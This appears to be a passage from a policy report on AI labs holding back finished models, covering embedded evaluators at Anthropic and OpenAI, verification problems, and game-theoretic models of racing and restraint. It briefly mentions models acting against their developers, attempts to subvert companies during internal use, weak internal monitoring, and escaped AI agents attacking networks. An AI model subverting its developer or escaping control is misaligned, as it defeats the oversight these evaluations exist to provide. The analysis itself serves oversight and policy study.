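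The review of 20 October dealt with the danger that models might act against their developer in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident their methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither.

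By then METR had much better access for other work. In September, Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, calling this the key step in making any commitment on pacing verifiable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

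Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release is not enough. Some of the worst accidents could happen during internal use long before release, and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Pre-release testing is even less adequate for a model held in reserve, because it may never be released.

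METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows some of what evaluators can learn. Bot Mutiny reports that between August and October, METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, and saw data on training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude. Brinsa reports that METR also checked Anthropic's public claim that the speedup was less than a factor of two. One leading indicator in the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

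People with that kind of access could probably find out whether a company was using a reserved model openly across its research teams. Six people in a company of thousands would have more trouble finding a small, deliberate violation. Anthropic's promise not to use new models for certain research in their first 14 days would make a good trial, because evaluators would be checking for a specific kind of use over a short, known period.

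OpenAI has offered narrower access. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but points out that in September Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. OpenAI instead gives each group what it needs for an agreed task. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

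Apollo can't publish a claim based on what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule is a sensible precaution against gossip, but it weakens insider testimony, the kind of evidence that exposed Biopreparat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

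### The White House accord and the line to Beijing

The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 gives outside evaluation some official backing. Mascellino lists four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks again, and a committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

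President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start", according to Basu. Its main weakness for checking a reserve is that the auditor reports to the company's own board, which has little reason to tell a competitor that the company broke a promise. The controls also concern whether models are safe, so a company could satisfy every auditor while using a withheld model for research.

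The United States and China have even less in place for checking each other's AI capabilities. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The published statements mention no inspections or exchange of data.

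A hotline could stop a misunderstanding from leading either side to use a capability it holds in reserve, though it can't show that either side is holding one back. If a swarm of escaped American AI agents attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for a deliberate deployment, much as people at Bari in 1943 first mistook American mustard gas for a German attack. An American official could call to explain, but whether Beijing believed the explanation would depend on evidence from other sources.

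### Proving a capability without revealing how it works

Better evidence that a capability is not being used usually reveals more about how a company built its model. To show that its computing power is idle, for example, a company has to disclose how much computing power it has and how it divides it among projects, which competitors would want to know. Anthropic gives this as a reason for using evaluators instead of publishing everything, and describes computing and training details as commercially sensitive.

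The same problem helped prevent inspections of biological laboratories. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of visits for the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and American defence research. Both objections had some basis. Forbidden and legitimate work use the same equipment, so an inspection light enough to protect a company's methods might well miss a violation.

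METR faced this problem when Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from its assessment of research speed. METR had the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some cuts hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers know that the missing evidence persuaded METR but cannot judge it themselves. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

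Arms inspectors have dealt with the problem by measuring as little as possible. The neutron detector helped them check how many warheads a missile carried but revealed little about the warheads' design. FlashProve similarly proves which weights produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. But it works only on answers that the company submits. Proving that a model has produced no others would require accounting for every chip that could have run it, including undeclared ones.

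A company can show everything to a trusted evaluator, who then publishes only a verdict. This is roughly what Anthropic does now, and it is the most practical method available. But secrets could then also leak from the evaluator. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may soon know more about the two companies' methods than either company knows about the other's. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

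A foreign government would also have to trust the evaluator. OpenAI might accept METR's findings about Anthropic, since both companies give METR access. The Chinese government has no such reason to rely on a nonprofit in California, and the US government would be no more willing to rely on a Chinese institute. The missile treaties avoided this problem by letting each country send its own inspectors, but neither government is likely to let the other's officials read its leading companies' training logs.

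## What game models say about whether a reserve slows or speeds a race

How closely rivals need to watch each other depends on how much a company could gain by cheating before anyone responded. Suppose two companies have each promised to hold back a model for as long as the other does. One secretly starts using its model and gains *v* a month. Its rival takes *m* months to notice and another *d* months to activate its own reserve. The cheat then loses *R*, the monthly value of mutual restraint, for *H* months. Cheating does not pay if

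$$v(m+d) < RH$$

For illustration, let *v* be 10, *R* be 2 and *H* be 24, so the cheat stands to lose 48. If detection and activation take a month each, it gains 20 and does better to keep its promise. If detection takes six months and activation takes three, it gains 90 and does better to cheat. It breaks even at a total delay of 4.8 months.

A reserve helps by shortening *d*. A rival with no model ready might need six months to train one. If it noticed the cheating after a month, the cheat would have gained 70 by the time it could respond. With a finished model, it could respond a month after noticing, and the gain would be 20. But a reserve does not shorten *m*, and it gives the cheat a finished model too. Schelling had the same worry about disarmed nuclear powers that were all ready to rearm.

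Hidden internal use makes restraint harder. Detection may take much longer, and the monthly gain, *v*, can grow if the model speeds up research. If *v* rises by 10 percent a month, nine months of cheating yield about 136 instead of 90, and the break-even delay falls to 4.1 months. A company that has pulled ahead may also suffer less when its rival deploys. If that halves *R*, the break-even delay falls further, to a little over two months.

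### How dangerous a race has to be

The sum above assumes a value for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, derive that value from the risk of a shared disaster. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a speed of zero to a maximum of one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below the maximum. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

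If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to stay level with safety, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Pacing together is therefore better for both firms when the risk is at least as large as the growth they give up:

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The term on the left is the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the model's changing risk. With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the effective hazard has to be at least 0.1. If time is measured in years, that is roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster per year of racing.

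Below 0.1, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Above a second threshold, (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 here, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would gain by changing course alone. The second threshold is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. Between 0.1 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

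A reserve pledge could make the most difference in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing there by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But it works only because both firms fear the disaster. If they put the effective hazard at only 5 percent a year, the threat of retaliation will not make them pace.

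Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. With a constant risk and *g* at 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.04 and 0.06. But in the model, a leader that slows down under the pacing strategy lets its rival catch up. If safety is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing.

### Hidden models and when the risk begins

In a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it. Hidden capability makes pacing harder because a firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, firms therefore keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the discount rate of 0.3 and constant hazard of 0.12 used above, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 2.4 years. At a hazard of 0.105, it is about six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest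 that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

This version assumes that profit and risk begin only when a model is released to the public. The unreleased models of 2026 do not fit that assumption, because they helped with their makers' research and some attacked outside systems. The table changes the assumption and keeps the other numbers, with the hazard at 0.12.

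| When profit begins | When risk begins | Longest lag at which secret racing does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| At deployment | At deployment | 2.4 years |
| During development | During development | 2.4 years |
| At deployment | During development | No limit |
| During development | At deployment | 7 months |

The conclusion about hidden capability still holds if profit and risk both begin earlier. If only the risk begins earlier, a cheater faces the danger for the whole lag before it earns anything, so secrecy is no longer an advantage. The temptation to cheat is strongest when a company profits from internal use and the danger comes mainly from release. The second row is probably closest to the situation in 2026, though it too leaves out how a better model speeds up the next round of research.

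In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk also comes from development. Building more advanced technology can cause a disaster, but using existing technology adds no danger. Firms can stop developing for good and keep profiting from what they have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in finite time, as long as the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going further. If they find out too slowly, neither may gain by stopping first, and they can race until a disaster happens.

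Faster detection does not always help in this model, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Two companies that each promised to stop after the other could similarly end up waiting for each other.

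If the danger comes from development, a promise not to deploy a finished model reduces future risk only if the developer also stops building more capable ones.

### Whether rivals slow down too

Economists disagree about whether one company's restraint slows its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going through a period of rapid AI progress. In an illustrative calibration, they get through it in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule on the share of resources they put into research. In the model, restraint by one laboratory does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as before.

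Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a more hopeful conclusion. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well. The disagreement is over whether a slower rival reduces a company's own reason to hurry. A reserve pledge gives competitors a reason to hold back that simple restraint doesn't, because if they deploy, the holder is free to deploy too. But in both models, more competitors can make each one race harder, which is a problem for a pledge between only two of them.

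*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market. Suppose private tests are perfectly reliable, a firm that releases early on its own can expect to lose 10, and the advantage of being first is worth 7. Neither firm then wants to release early alone. But if both release early, they split the market and the expected loss, so each loses only 5. A firm that expects its rival to release early is therefore better off doing the same, because it would give up 7 by waiting.

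The firms can therefore end up both waiting or both rushing, although waiting would be better for each. A promise to release only if the other does could help them here, because each would want to keep it. Both would rush anyway if the advantage of going first were worth more than 10, and both would wait without a promise if it were worth less than 5.

Choi and colleagues also find that a firm may wait to learn from its rival's release, especially when the two systems use similar methods. Outsiders can't easily tell this waiting from restraint. Learning from the rival also weakens the threat behind a reserve, because if the rival's release goes badly, the holder learns that its own model is probably dangerous too, just when its pledge frees it to deploy.

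Some arguments for racing treat AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this with a game in which each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. They reject this model, partly because a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. Even with these scores, if the game is repeated, a country that races alone scores 4 a round only until its rival responds. Both then score 2 a round, less than the 3 they would get by holding back.

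Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two states would benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give these results:

- Neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if a catastrophe would cost at least 1.6 times what a safe win is worth.
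- A state should pause even while its rival races only if a catastrophe would cost at least 8.9 times as much as a safe win is worth.

Between the two figures, each state should pause if it expects the other to pause. A conditional pledge could help in that range, but the model has only one round, so it cannot show whether the threat to resume would work. If the losing state still gets 30 percent of the prize, the lower figure falls to about 0.8. Sharing the benefits of AI might therefore help a moratorium as much as warning about its dangers would.

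### Leaders and laggards

Rivals are rarely evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues find a range of conditions in which the leader would pause but the laggard would race, because the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, the leader keeps the laggard from racing by sharing knowledge. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, and in return the laggard does no research towards a transformative breakthrough. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing or the laggard drops out.

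The size of the gap can decide whether such a deal works. In one example, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to accept the deal. At three or more, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it won't keep sharing. Sharing maintains the gap, so the laggard can still punish a broken promise. Regular cash payments can fail because they let the gap grow. The laggard can foresee that the leader will eventually stop paying, and may therefore refuse the deal from the start.

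A reserve without sharing has the same weakness as the cash payments if the holder keeps improving its model while a weaker rival waits, because the rival's threat loses force every month. Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can sometimes survive when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This is more likely if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are frequent and harmful, since secret research is then less worthwhile.

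Their real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. But some studies they cite found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Separating beneficial technology from dangerous technology would be even harder for AI. Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements, so a leader that shared its general methods might also be sharing the dangerous capability.

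### Telling rivals about a dangerous capability

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a danger only after finding verifiable evidence of it. The evidence helps defenders prepare, but it is also a sign that the laboratory has made progress. If that progress looks threatening enough to a rival, the rival will sometimes speed up, even though it accepts that the danger is real. Paying laboratories to report dangers can produce more warnings and make each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a narrower, confidential channel for warnings can greatly reduce this effect.

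A holder could therefore disclose its model privately to defenders and the rivals it wants to restrain, without announcing it to the whole industry. But private warnings have to be believable. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, rivals suspect each other of exaggerating dangers to gain an advantage, and selective disclosure makes the suspicion worse. A warning is most credible to a rival that can almost verify the evidence itself. That rival also learns the least from the disclosure, so it is safest to disclose a reserve to a close competitor. A rival further behind may find the claim hard to check and still take it as a reason to hurry.

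A visible accident might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. An accident short of catastrophe may convince both sides that the danger is greater than they thought, but each still fears that the other will deploy first. The paper argues that an accident would help only if it led to rules that changed the payoffs, such as legal liability for harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger does favour restraint because firms that hold back together avoid the risk, but restraint doesn't protect one side if the race will continue regardless.

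### Making the promise believable

A government that expects AI to give a rival overwhelming power might attack before the AI is ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a preventive war is especially plausible if the rival cannot credibly commit not to use AI to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make that commitment credible.

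A country may not need complete reassurance to refrain from attacking. Suppose it would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 100 from domination by its rival. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent. A promise that lowers its estimate from 30 percent to 15 percent could therefore prevent the war. This is why Patell and Guest consider restraint more feasible when other countries are unsure what American AI could do or how the United States would use it.

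The most familiar method is tying hands, which means ensuring that whoever makes a promise would suffer for breaking it, usually through damage to their reputation. In Patell and Guest's basic model, an aggressive state keeps its word only if the harm from breaking it would be at least as great as the benefit of domination. If domination is worth 100 and the damage to its reputation is 30, the state will make the promise, wait until it has the AI and then break it. A peaceful state would make the same promise, so rivals can't tell from the promise which kind of state made it.

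Spending heavily in advance to appear peaceful works even less well. An aggressive state that has spent 30 still gains 100 by dominating its rivals, because it can't recover the 30 whatever it does next. It also gains more than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive war, so it is at least as willing to spend the 30.

Advanced AI weakens both methods. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and less dependent on others. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders find power more tempting once they have it. Companies have similar problems on a smaller scale. A chief executive who made a reserve pledge could be replaced, and a company that expected its model to transform the economy might care little about its present reputation.

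Escrow creates a more concrete penalty. The United States could keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely, with the host agreeing to seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Companies could deposit money on similar terms. In the example that opened this section, a cheat gained 90 and lost 48 when detection was slow. Forfeiting a deposit of more than 42 on detection would make restraint the better choice again. The deposit would have to grow with the value of cheating, and it would not penalize cheating that no one detected. A country with overwhelming power might also take its deposit back by force.

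A foreclosure guarantee goes further and removes the ability to do harm. A country might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. No one yet knows how to ensure such refusals, and other countries would also have to confirm that it had no secret systems. The permitted systems might still help to invent new weapons or build unrestricted successors. A complete guarantee would also defeat the purpose of a reserve, because a country that could never deploy its model could not threaten to respond with it.

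A reserve needs a lock that opens only when a rival deploys. Patell and Guest discuss a military version called an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The owner might try to trick the shield into detecting a false attack, while an enemy might try to hide a real one. A lock on a model would have to detect a rival's deployment, and people already find it hard to define deployment. The holder would also have to prove that it had no unlocked copy of the weights.

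### What the models leave out

None of these game models represents a full reserve pledge, with a finished AI model, a stated trigger and rivals who may disagree about whether the trigger has occurred. Several assume the players agree about the danger. In practice, one company might think a year of racing carries a 20 percent risk of disaster while its competitor thinks the risk is 2 percent. With the numbers used earlier, the first company would want to pace and the second would race. Roussel and colleagues say their model omits differing beliefs, additional players and the domestic politics that can make leaders favour short-term gains.

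The models also mostly leave out leakage, which could give the capability to someone who never joined the pledge. They often leave out the harm to everyone else, too. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about wider losses.

Mistakes about whether a rival has deployed may matter most for a reserve. A threat to race forever does no harm in a model where no one misreads the evidence. But if there were a 2 percent chance each month that one company wrongly concluded the other had deployed, the chance of at least one such mistake in two years would be about 38 percent. A more forgiving pledge could require a period of investigation before anyone responded. A month's investigation would give a cheat another month's advantage, though, so the companies would have to detect real cheating faster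 to make up for it.
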